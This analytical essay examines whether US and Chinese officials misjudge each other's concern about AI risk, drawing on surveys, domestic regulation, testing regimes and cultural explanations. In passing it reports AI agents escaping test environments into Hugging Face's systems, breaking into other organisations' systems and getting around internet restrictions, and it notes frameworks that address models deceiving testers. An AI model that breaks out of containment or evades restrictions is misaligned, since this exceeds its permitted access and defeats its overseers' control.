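Different things would reassure people who hold these two views. Someone who believes Trump's remark would want to see firm Chinese limits on Chinese companies. Someone who believes Global Times would not be reassured by American safety rules, because they would expect the United States to use those rules against China. They would find a proposal more persuasive if it required the United States to give something up and left China no further behind. Sun suggests starting with narrow risks that both governments want to avoid, where each can verify how the risk is handled.

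The two governments also disagree about who is involved. Trump told Douthat that the race was between the United States and China, with nobody else in it. The Chinese foreign ministry insists that many countries must take part in governing AI. An American may take this as a way of avoiding a deal, and a Chinese diplomat may take the demand for a two-country deal as a way of shutting out China's friends. Either could then conclude that the other side refuses to cooperate, when the dispute is about which countries should take part.

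Trump suspects that fear of AI helps China, much as Global Times suspects that it helps the United States. People who hold either suspicion will give less weight to warnings about AI from the country they think benefits.

P1 therefore needs narrower wording. The public statements support the claim that each government distrusts the other's behaviour or intentions over AI, but they give much less support to the claim that either thinks the other is indifferent to the dangers. The best evidence that Washington thinks this is Trump's remark and the second-hand complaints after Geneva, and the evidence that Beijing does is weaker still.

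### What surveys have asked

Surveys could show how common these beliefs are, but the most relevant recent ones sampled the general public, students and chatbot users, not the serving officials whose beliefs P1 is about.

The most relevant study is Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (2025), based on parallel surveys in the United States and China. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between. An earlier description of the study, *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals*, specifies that this meant trust to lead global AI governance.

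Li's result doesn't show what Americans believe about China's intentions. An American voter could think China's leaders are terrified of runaway AI and still not want them to write the world's rules. The result is equally consistent with believing that China doesn't care about AI safety, would refuse to cooperate, or would cheat on an agreement. It is also consistent with ordinary national loyalty.

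There is some reason to think that loyalty to one's own government affects these perceptions. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 adults in mainland China between February and April 2025. All had recently used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product, and many were young students. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "officials dealing with AI's challenges are trustworthy". Those with more trust in Chinese institutions also felt more emotional trust in the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller among those with less institutional trust. The survey did not cover American intentions, but if attitudes to one's own government affect opinions of a chatbot, they probably also affect opinions of a foreign government's AI policy.

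Li also found that people who think AI is good for society, and who favour international cooperation, trusted nearly everyone more, including the rival. Li suggests that talking about shared benefits might narrow the gap. The correlation does not establish this, because trusting people may be more positive about both AI and foreigners.

Larger international polls have a similar limit. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries and included questions on trust in the United States and China to regulate AI, not on whether either wants to cooperate. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, though not in China. In 11 of the 15, respondents saw China as the leader in AI, but the poll also found less trust in its models, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global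 race but lack in trust*. People who think China is ahead do not necessarily think it is careless.

Other polls measure people's own views of the risks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, a study of students at elite Chinese universities, cites two. In a 2023 American poll, an estimated 51 per cent of adults supported a pause in AI development and 25 per cent opposed it. In a Chinese poll by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, 27.4 per cent supported pausing work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and about 91 per cent wanted a compulsory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services.

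The survey questions differ too much to compare the two countries. To measure a perception gap, a pollster would also have to ask Americans to guess the Chinese figures, and Chinese respondents to guess the American ones. If most Americans guessed that 20 per cent of the Chinese sample wanted compulsory rules, when the actual figure was 91 per cent, they would be wrong by 71 points. A pollster surveying officials would have to ask about the other government rather than its public, and ask separately whether they expect it to be indifferent to AI safety, refuse to cooperate or cheat on an agreement.

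### Belief or bargaining?

Without such a survey, P1 rests on public statements, which officials make for many purposes. Trump made his "no guardrails" remark while arguing about how far to regulate American companies. Twelve days after the broadcast, he talked about "joint guardrails" with China. Xi may have changed Trump's mind in Shenzhen the day before, but it seems at least as likely that Trump made the first remark to justify not regulating at home and the second to advertise a successful summit.

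Chinese statements raise the same problem. Guo spoke ten days before Xi was expected to meet Trump, with AI likely to be on the agenda, so he had good reason not to commit his government on the pace of development. The Commerce Ministry's response on distillation threatened countermeasures if Washington put pressure on Chinese companies but also offered constructive talks on AI, which sounds like a negotiating position. Even China's language of cooperation is probably a mix of real conviction and diplomatic strategy, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

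Some public statements are still useful evidence of belief, especially those that do not suit the speaker's side. Xiao, who works at a Chinese university and writes largely in defence of China's record, observed that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue and gave Washington credit for its interest in shared risks. Neither point helps the argument that the United States is to blame for the lack of cooperation, so both are probably sincere. Trump's remark about China is weaker evidence because it supported a policy he already favoured.

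We can learn more from actions, because each belief should lead a government to behave differently. American officials who thought China was indifferent would have little use for an incident channel, since they would expect nobody in Beijing to be watching. Their agreement to set one up is only slight evidence that they don't hold this belief, because the announcement required almost nothing of them and the channel was not yet working by mid-November. Officials who expected China to refuse would put their effort into agreements with allies. Those who expected China to cheat might sign an agreement, but they would press for inspections and share only what would do little harm if misused.

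Private records, such as negotiating instructions, intelligence assessments and minutes of meetings, would be the best evidence of what each government believes, because officials have no voters or foreign diplomats to impress there. Suppose a memo to Bessent predicted that Chinese officials would conceal serious accidents, and he withheld technical details from them for that reason. That would be better evidence of his beliefs than his television interviews.

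## What each government has done about AI risk

A secret American memo about Beijing's intentions would show what officials in Washington believe, but not whether they are right. To test each government's beliefs about the other, we have to look at what the other has done. P2, the premise that each side underestimates the other's interest in safety, depends on this evidence. Domestic measures can count against the suspicion that a government doesn't care about AI safety, but not against the suspicion that it would refuse to cooperate.

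### Talk, cost and motive

In July 2026 Xi Jinping devoted one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety. Xiao quotes him as saying that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". A leader who didn't worry about AI might say this too, because it makes a good impression and requires no sacrifice. Game theorists call such statements *cheap talk*. A *costly signal*, by contrast, is an act that a government indifferent to safety would be unlikely to take, because it means giving up money, speed or freedom of action.

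Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing cares about AI accidents. She thinks a speech like Xi's is 90 per cent likely whether or not Beijing cares, so hearing it should not change her estimate. Now suppose Chinese regulators hold back a profitable model for two months because it gave too much help with biological weapons. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a government that cares would do this, and only a 5 per cent chance that an indifferent one would. Her estimate should rise to 40/(40 + 5), or about 89 per cent.

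The figures are invented, but they show why an act's cost alone isn't enough to establish that a government cares about AI risk. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a government that cares is to do the same thing than one that doesn't. China spends a great deal on controlling what chatbots say about politics, and it would do so even if nobody in Beijing had ever worried about AI escaping human control. So for each expensive act, we also need to ask what other reasons the government might have had.

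Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that leading Chinese scientists mostly discuss these dangers in Chinese, often at events with only Chinese audiences, and that nobody promotes the speeches abroad. The speeches are therefore unlikely to be a show for foreigners, and they are some evidence of concern. Some of these scientists have also done more than talk. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, but his academy has produced little safety research. There is stronger evidence of concern from Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, because the laboratory supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China.

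### What a chatbot needs before launch in China

Before launching a public chatbot in mainland China, a company may have to pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials can inspect the chatbot's training data, how that data was labelled, and its algorithms. After launch, the company must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, describes these rules in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

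These rules are binding and give officials real power over a product. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls them the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations and says they did not dramatically slow innovation. He means this as praise, but it also makes the rules a weaker signal, since they burdened Chinese developers less than one might expect.

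China's early AI rules were mainly about political content, which is another reason to doubt that registration reflects a fear of runaway AI. Registration is still good evidence that Beijing will restrain its companies.

The rules also don't yet cover a laboratory that trains a powerful model and runs it only on its own computers, because the duties apply when a company offers a service to the public. In July, OpenAI agents escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If a Chinese laboratory's agents had done the same, the accident could have happened before the rules applied to them.

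More recent rules deal with how AI affects its users. China's regulation on companion chatbots, which simulate friends or lovers, took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final text softened several requirements but strengthened the protection of children. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires a parent's consent for users under 14. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, would disable their customisable humanlike agents as the rules approached. This suggests that they expected officials to enforce the regulation.

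China has more plans than rules for AI agents. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. So far, the work has mostly consisted of writing the report.

### Guidance on the gravest dangers

Chinese officials address dangerous capabilities mainly through TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the CAC guides. The 2025 revision introduced a system for grading risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies behind the new US-China dialogue, calls the revision the closest thing China has to an official classification of the risks from the most advanced models.

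The Chinese government released a third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the country's cybersecurity week in Jinan, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported. It covers AI that improves itself, models that deceive the people testing them, and models that break out of test environments. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. According to OhmyNews, the advice on agents resembles the way a company manages staff. Each agent gets its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, a person approves risky actions, and the operator cancels the agent's credentials when it is taken out of service. The framework still lists foreign export controls as a safety risk.

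None of this is compulsory. Zhao notes that the framework gives independent evaluators no legal right to monitor a model continuously during training. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding law and was instead keeping its influence through yearly updates to the framework. According to AI Safety in China, the AI clause added in China's revision of its Cybersecurity Law imposed no new legal requirements.

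The framework may still lead to firmer rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the second version could preview technical standards and possibly regulation, and TC260's chatbot requirements did become a national standard. But officials may not have decided how worried to be. In May a speaker on ChinaTalk said that the Chinese government had raised AI safety as a topic but hadn't made up its mind about it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority, because it thought such an event unlikely in the near term. Such a candid ranking is unlikely to be propaganda for foreigners, and it suggests moderate concern.

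### Research, and what developers publish

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, counts technical papers from China on the dangers of the most advanced models. Its annual reports record steady growth:

- Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 papers a month over the previous half-year.
- The 2025 edition found that the monthly average had risen from 11 to 26 within a year, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*.
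- The 2026 edition found a further rise of roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, as the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports.

If the last rise started from about 26 papers a month, it ended at about 42. Concordia may have changed its way of counting, because the 2024 report gives a higher figure than the starting point in the 2025 edition. The 60 per cent rise in safety papers would also be less impressive if papers on making AI more powerful had doubled. Even so, more Chinese researchers are working on safety when they could be doing something more profitable.

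ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is a lack of money, not ideology. Independent safety organisations have almost no funding, partly because Chinese law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party. Worrying about AI can be a well-paid career in San Francisco, but in China it is "more of a hobby". The small number of safety organisations therefore doesn't show that Chinese people are unconcerned. The lack of funding is a weaker defence of the government, which wrote the charity rules and could pay for the work itself.

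Leading Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results for their models. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found specific safety results for 31 (3.6 per cent), and only nine had results at or before launch. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model that covered all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

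The 3.6 per cent figure counts releases, so a company that published safety results for its best model and none for 20 minor ones would score poorly. Concordia's 2026 report counted companies instead and found that five of ten leading developers had published safety results with at least one release in the past year. Companies may also run tests and keep the results private. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches.

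Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, but most did not quickly publish test results. Concordia's 2025 edition examined 13 leading developers and found that only three had published specific safety results. None had published results on chemical or biological weapons or on loss of control.

There are signs of change in the autumn of 2026. The headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* include a staged release of Z.ai's model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on using Moonshot AI's model Kimi for offensive hacking. The staged release is the most interesting of these because it slows the company down, but it is still a company's decision, and we can't tell how far the government pushed for it.

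### Who checks the developers in China?

According to Asia Society, no Chinese body yet has both the skill to test the most advanced models and the authority to stop their release. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network that does no testing itself, though several of its members do. CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Concordia monitors models itself but has no power over what companies release.

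Enforcement therefore varies with the kind of risk. The CAC can keep an unregistered chatbot from the public. But SemiAnalysis found no mandatory requirements based on a model's capabilities, so officials have almost nothing to enforce when those capabilities are dangerous.

Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but do not require them to tell the public. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville gives the example of Z.ai, which took down a public list of software flaws that its model had found and said that it would publish future findings through state databases. Officials in Beijing might thus learn of an accident quickly and tell no one else. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, shares this fear. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of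 It*, she cites the government's handling of Covid-19 to suggest that it would not share what happened in a major AI incident. An American official could accept everything above about Chinese rules and still doubt that Beijing would use the incident channel.

### How Washington tests models

The American government seems to have more expertise in testing advanced models than the Chinese government, but it has fewer binding rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI under voluntary agreements, and it can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Two months later, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order.

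Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models on classified systems to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The agency and Anthropic also developed filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning the method. The testing began under Biden, and Asia Society describes it as ongoing, so it is a better guide to lasting American concern than either president's speeches.

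The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that does well enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and the order encourages but does not require its developer to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Government testers could use that time to find out, for example, whether the model could break into a power grid.

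The government might also want such a test for reasons other than safety. The National Security Agency, which helps run the process, attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Early access to a model that is good at hacking would be useful to the agency even if nobody there worried about safety. The nuclear tests are harder to explain that way, since the United States can already build nuclear weapons without AI.

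The administration has also imposed mandatory restrictions at least once. In June it used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5, because foreign adversaries or other groups might get around its safeguards. The government had lifted the restrictions by 6 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. For a few weeks, Washington limited a leading American company's sales because of a danger in its product. This was the costliest federal measure of the year, but also the easiest for a sceptic in Beijing to dismiss, because it applied only to foreigners.

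### The accord, the states and the companies

CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that Donald Trump rejected calls for stronger rules on 14 September, writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Fifteen days later, he and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the news outlet NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would not be fined, but would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

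American states have gone further than Washington. OhmyNews notes that laws in states such as California and companies' own policies fill the gap left by the lack of uniform federal rules. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. State laws can bind developers whose models people use worldwide, including in China. But these laws are weak evidence of what the president wants, and governors cannot sign an AI agreement with Xi.

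The strongest American signals have come from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems, although, as Colville notes, no comprehensive federal rule required them to. Axios reported that OpenAI said in August it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause after another of its agents got around internet restrictions. Pausing costs money and lets competitors catch up, so a developer indifferent to human control would have found it easier to carry on, though OpenAI may also have been thinking of its lawsuits and reputation.

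Cooperation between the companies has been harder. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to test each other's public models. If two companies in the same city find this difficult, two rival governments are likely to find it harder.

### Limits accepted together

Neither government has accepted a joint limit that would slow its AI development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that before the September summit Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China's position was the same. In Shenzhen in November he spoke against "globalist" regulation. Bill Bishop concluded in September, in *Xi’s India trip; US-China and AI; MSS head on AI* in his newsletter Sinocism, that the American government had no interest in slowing AI development, so expectations for the dialogue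 should be lowered.

Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, says the Chinese government wants an equal say in setting international standards. China has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai to pursue this. Founding an international body takes money and diplomatic effort, but it also gives the host influence over the rules. A government that wanted only influence would have done the same, so the organisation is weak evidence that China is ready to give anything up.

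Sheehan thinks binding agreements with "real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. He recommends that each country make its own systems safer while exchanging testing methods and warnings. Such exchanges would require each side to give up some secrecy but would not slow it down. He also says the US should refuse if China offers safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, because a half-hearted concession would not solve a technical problem.

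The main acts look like this when sorted by what they cost:

| Act | Cost | Meaning of safety it mainly serves | What it shows about willingness to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | |
| Xi's Shanghai speech | almost none | human control; misuse | very little |
| Registration and testing of public AI services | moderate | political order; reliable products | nothing: China acts alone |
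| Rules on companion chatbots | moderate: companies withdraw products | reliable products, especially for children | nothing: China acts alone |
| Governance framework, 2025 and 2026 versions | low: guidance only | all four meanings | slight: it gives negotiators a list of risks to discuss |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | moderate, but it brings influence | not yet clear | readiness to join rules that China helps to write |
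| **United States** | | | |
| CAISI and nuclear-risk testing | low to moderate | misuse | nothing directly, though the methods could be shared |
| June executive order | low: companies may refuse | misuse, mainly cyberattacks | very little |
| Restriction on Fable 5 | high for one company, for a few weeks | misuse | nothing: it shut foreigners out |
| White House accord | low: unenforceable | reliable products; human control | nothing: it binds no government |
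| OpenAI's pauses | high for the company | human control | nothing about the government |
| **Both** | | | |
| 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | low: no inspections | human control | some: a narrow limit that both leaders accepted |
| Incident channel | low until it carries real reports | not yet defined | some: readiness in principle to share warnings |

### Two accusations

Trump's remark that "China has no guardrails" is false. A Chinese company must register a new chatbot before releasing it to the public, and it can't sell virtual girlfriends to 15-year-olds. American federal law has no equivalent registration system, so in this respect Chinese developers work under tighter rules than their American competitors. They advanced quickly under those rules, which is a difficulty for Trump's argument that American rules would give China the lead.

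China has no binding rule that requires developers to test a model for help with biological weapons, or for attempts to escape human control, before it reaches a certain level of ability. Chinese companies also publish very little about such tests. Americans could fairly make this narrower criticism, though the US federal government does not require these tests either.

Some American officials plainly worry about what American AI could do. The US government has tested Anthropic's systems for nuclear risks since 2024 and, in June, restricted an American product at some cost to its maker. It would have little reason to examine American models if its talk of safety were only a pretext for holding China back, as Chinese critics allege.

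But a government can sincerely fear AI risk and still use that fear against a rival. Each federal measure above serves American security, and none commits the United States to a limit in exchange for a Chinese one. With the Fable 5 restriction, the government went further and treated foreign users as the danger. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to suspect that the current administration wants to decide by itself what safety requires, though they would be wrong to conclude that Americans don't care about AI safety.

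P2 is therefore right that neither government is indifferent to AI risk. Both have acted at home, and the evidence for this is strongest on misuse in the United States and on consumer products in China. The evidence on human control is thinner in both countries and consists mostly of guidance, research and company decisions. P2 has much less support on joint limits, because officials in either capital who expect the other government to refuse any sacrifice have not yet seen an offer that would prove them wrong.

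## Whether culture explains the difference

According to P3, when officials wrongly think the other government is indifferent to AI risk, the cause is exaggerated assumptions about the other country's culture. P3 would be wrong if those assumptions were accurate and the two cultures really did lead people to different views of AI. It would also be wrong if officials misjudged each other for reasons unrelated to culture, such as one bad meeting in Geneva.

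### What counts as culture

For P3, *culture* must mean values and habits of thought that people in a society widely share, pass down through generations and change slowly. Commentators often use the word for other differences between China and the United States.

| | What it is | How fast it can change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | widely shared values and habits of thought | over decades | how comfortable people feel with a machine that seems to have emotions |
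| Political system | the rules about who holds power and who can check them | usually slowly, sometimes overnight | American courts can overrule a president; Chinese courts cannot overrule the Party |
| Ideology | the political ideas that a party or government professes | over years, often with a new leader | "core socialist values"; Trump's hostility to "globalist" rules |
| Strategic culture | lasting assumptions among a state's security elite about conflict, trust and the use of force | over decades | a belief that rivals offer talks mainly to gain time |
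| Current policy | what a government has decided to do for now | in a day | Trump's withdrawal of Biden's order on AI |

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) define culture more broadly in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, counting policies and media as parts of a culture and stressing that cultures keep changing. This definition suits their purpose of helping designers make AI for different groups of people. But it would make China's chatbot rules part of Chinese culture, so we couldn't use it to test whether Chinese culture caused those rules.

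People can easily mistake government censorship for a reflection of cultural values. An American who asks a Chinese chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989 and gets no answer might conclude that Chinese people value social harmony above free speech. In *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Gabbott comes close to this mistake when she contrasts the United States with "Chinese society, where censorship has dominated since the early days". The rest of her article argues that people exaggerate the differences between the two countries, so she probably chose the phrase for convenience.

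A more direct cause of the chatbot's silence is the standard that has Chinese developers test their models for violations of "core socialist values". If Chinese engineers and users all agreed with the Party about what a chatbot should say, the government would hardly need such tests. Most people in Taiwan speak Mandarin and share much of the same heritage, but they have a free press and no such rule, so the censorship of models in China reflects its government rather than Chinese culture.

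Political rules can last as long as cultural habits, and decades of censorship may change what people expect to read. The distinction between culture and political rules still matters in practice. An American negotiator who attributes censorship to culture might expect every Chinese scientist to share the Party's idea of safety, while one who attributes it to a rule will expect trouble only on the subjects the rule covers. The two governments do not need to disagree about biological weapons.

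### The argument that misunderstanding does the damage

P3 draws on *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), a paper by five researchers from Britain and China. It compares Europe and North America with East Asia, but much of it is about the United States and China.

They begin with the mistrust between American and Chinese scholars, technologists and policymakers, which they trace to two sources. One is a history of political tension. The other is a belief that "Western" and "Eastern" philosophy have produced values that nobody can reconcile. They then argue that people overrate this second problem, because much of what looks like a clash of values is misunderstanding. Three of their examples are:

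- **Privacy.** Westerners often assume that Chinese people and officials care little about personal data. But China's Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 that November for failing to meet privacy standards.
- **Social credit.** Western politicians and journalists have described a single score that rates all 1.4 billion Chinese citizens. Scholars who studied the system found a web of separate schemes, with financial institutions giving out most of the scores.
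- **The 2017 AI plan.** Some English translations had China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. A translation closer to the original has "a primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the industries of AI.

Some Chinese perceptions of the West are also mistaken. At a workshop the researchers held in July 2019, Chinese scholars said their compatriots tended to treat the United States as the whole of the West, and so missed how much American privacy law differs from European.

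ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors argue that real differences in values need not prevent cooperation. Countries don't need common rules on everything, and they can agree on a rule for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*. For example, one government might want AI agents kept out of hospital networks because it values each patient's rights, and another because it fears public disorder. Both could sign the same ban. Wong objects that such rules may end up too thin to mean anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh et al. reply that a rule is sturdier when several traditions support it.

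Their proposals are mostly for universities: joint research, better translations of important documents, conferences that move between continents, and exchanges for doctoral students and young researchers.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues claim only that misunderstanding matters more, relative to real disagreement, "than is often supposed". That would be true if most people supposed that misunderstanding caused 5 per cent of the mistrust and the true figure was 20 per cent. Disagreement or rivalry could still account for the rest. The researchers did not try to measure the shares. They also say that power and political tension probably create barriers of their own, which they leave for others to study.

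Their examples are stronger evidence of misunderstanding between the two countries than of P3. Only the privacy example is clearly about cultural values. The social credit story misdescribed a policy, and the two readings of the 2017 plan differ over "a" versus "the". According to Gabbott, the gentler reading comes from Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, who had an obvious reason to prefer it. ÓhÉigeartaigh himself told Gabbott that he worried about people using the need to "stay ahead of China" to justify moving too fast, which they may do even if they understand China well.

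P3 also needs evidence that officials think in cultural terms. The paper gives one striking example from 2019, when Kiron Skinner, the State Department's director of policy planning, said of China, "This is a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology." She was not talking about AI safety, and she cited ideology as well as civilization. The 2026 complaints about AI did not depend on claims about culture. Trump said that China had no guardrails and that Xi's word was law, which is a claim about rules and power. Chinese officials and newspapers complained about American motives.

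### The case for a real cultural division

The strongest case for a cultural division starts with the public's hopes for AI. In a 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 85 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38 per cent of US respondents, according to Malay Mail (2026). Ipsos (2026) also found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI.

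People's behaviour at work is consistent with this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More than 80 per cent of Chinese employees said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. The survey was online, so it may have over-represented young, urban and educated people in poorer countries, though the researchers say the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education.

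Psychologists have a cultural explanation for such gaps. On their account, many European Americans grow up thinking of a person as a separate individual who acts on their surroundings, while many Chinese people grow up thinking of a person as part of a web of relationships, whose surroundings act on them in turn. Ge and colleagues predicted that this difference would affect what people want from machines, and asked Chinese, European American and African American respondents to imagine their ideal future AI. Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to connect with it. They were also more willing to accept an AI with autonomy, spontaneity and emotions. African Americans' answers shared features with those of both other groups.

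Some cultural explanations draw on philosophy. Younas (2025) argues in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* that Western writers tend to imagine advanced AI as a dangerous new species, while Confucian thought focuses on how to fit a powerful newcomer into an ordered set of relationships. A scholar of European and Chinese AI law told Gabbott that the biggest difference between the two was that Europe had no equivalent of the Confucian value of harmony.

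One could argue from these points that people who want to connect with AI will worry less about losing control of it, so their government will feel less pressure to prepare for that danger. Foreigners who notice the lack of alarm would then be right to attribute it to culture.

The first step is weak because Ge and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and because a person can want a warm, spontaneous AI companion without wanting one that breaks into hospitals. Chinese respondents found it "less important to control" AI, but that is a comparison and does not mean they were happy to give up control.

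The inference from public hope about AI to government neglect of its risks is even weaker. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 2,000 adults in each of seven countries in December 2025. Agreement that AI needs regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Chinese respondents could be enthusiastic about AI and still want the government to regulate it. We should be cautious about the level of Chinese support, though, since nobody seems to know how many Chinese respondents would tell a pollster if they opposed government regulation.

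Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. One proposal might put safety first, rely on government and apply within one country, while the other put innovation first, relied on companies and applied internationally. The researchers varied these features over many choices to work out how much each one mattered. Across all seven countries, respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. Chinese respondents also preferred safety, but by a small enough margin that it could be due to chance (p = 0.072).

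This is the best evidence of a difference between the two publics on safety itself. But India's preference for safety was also weak, and India does not share China's Confucian tradition. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on economic growth because both countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of development. The KPMG-Melbourne results fit this explanation. Besides China, the countries where more than 80 per cent of employees regularly used AI were India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have little in common culturally.

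American and Chinese respondents had fairly similar views on who should regulate AI. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in the other five countries preferred international regulation. A theory based on Confucianism would not have predicted this similarity, which Lundgren and Tallberg link to the two countries' leading positions in AI.

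### Does trust have to come first?

A different cultural argument is about diplomats rather than the public. Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western governments tend to think rules and openness can build trust gradually, while in China's diplomatic and security culture, trust is more often a precondition for cooperation.

If this is true, it could cause the kind of mistake that P1 describes. Because the two governments don't trust each other, an American negotiator might propose that Chinese and American engineers watch each other's safety tests. A Chinese negotiator might turn the proposal down for the same reason. The American would conclude that China was not interested in safety, and the Chinese negotiator would suspect a plan to spy on Chinese laboratories. Better translation would not help, because each would have understood the other's words correctly.

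Xiao gives no evidence for the contrast, such as a comparison of past agreements. In the same article, Xiao recommends limited cooperation that does not depend on trust, including exchanges about AI accidents and communication channels for crises. Six months later, the Chinese government agreed to an incident channel with a country it did not trust. Many Americans also treat trust as a precondition, such as those who oppose any AI agreement because they expect China to cheat.

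The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston found good reason to be wary of contrasts like this. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), he examined a common belief that Chinese strategists, influenced by Confucius and Sun Tzu, preferred diplomacy and defence to force. He read the Seven Military Classics, which Chinese officers had studied for centuries, and records of how the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) dealt with the Mongols.

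Johnston found two sets of ideas. One was Confucian and praised virtue and accommodation. The other treated conflict as normal and held that force was the best way to deal with an enemy when circumstances allowed. Ming officials often used the first to justify their actions but mostly acted on the second. They were more inclined to attack when the dynasty was strong, and to defend or make concessions when it was weak. European statesmen of the same period would have found this approach familiar.

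Johnston still thought culture mattered, and he argued that the harsher outlook was itself a tradition that Chinese officials learned. His evidence is centuries old, so it can't show what Chinese diplomats think about AI. But anyone who had relied on the Confucian texts would have badly misjudged the Ming, and a modern scholar's statement about how Chinese diplomats see trust should also be checked against what those diplomats do.

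### Students in Beijing, voters in America

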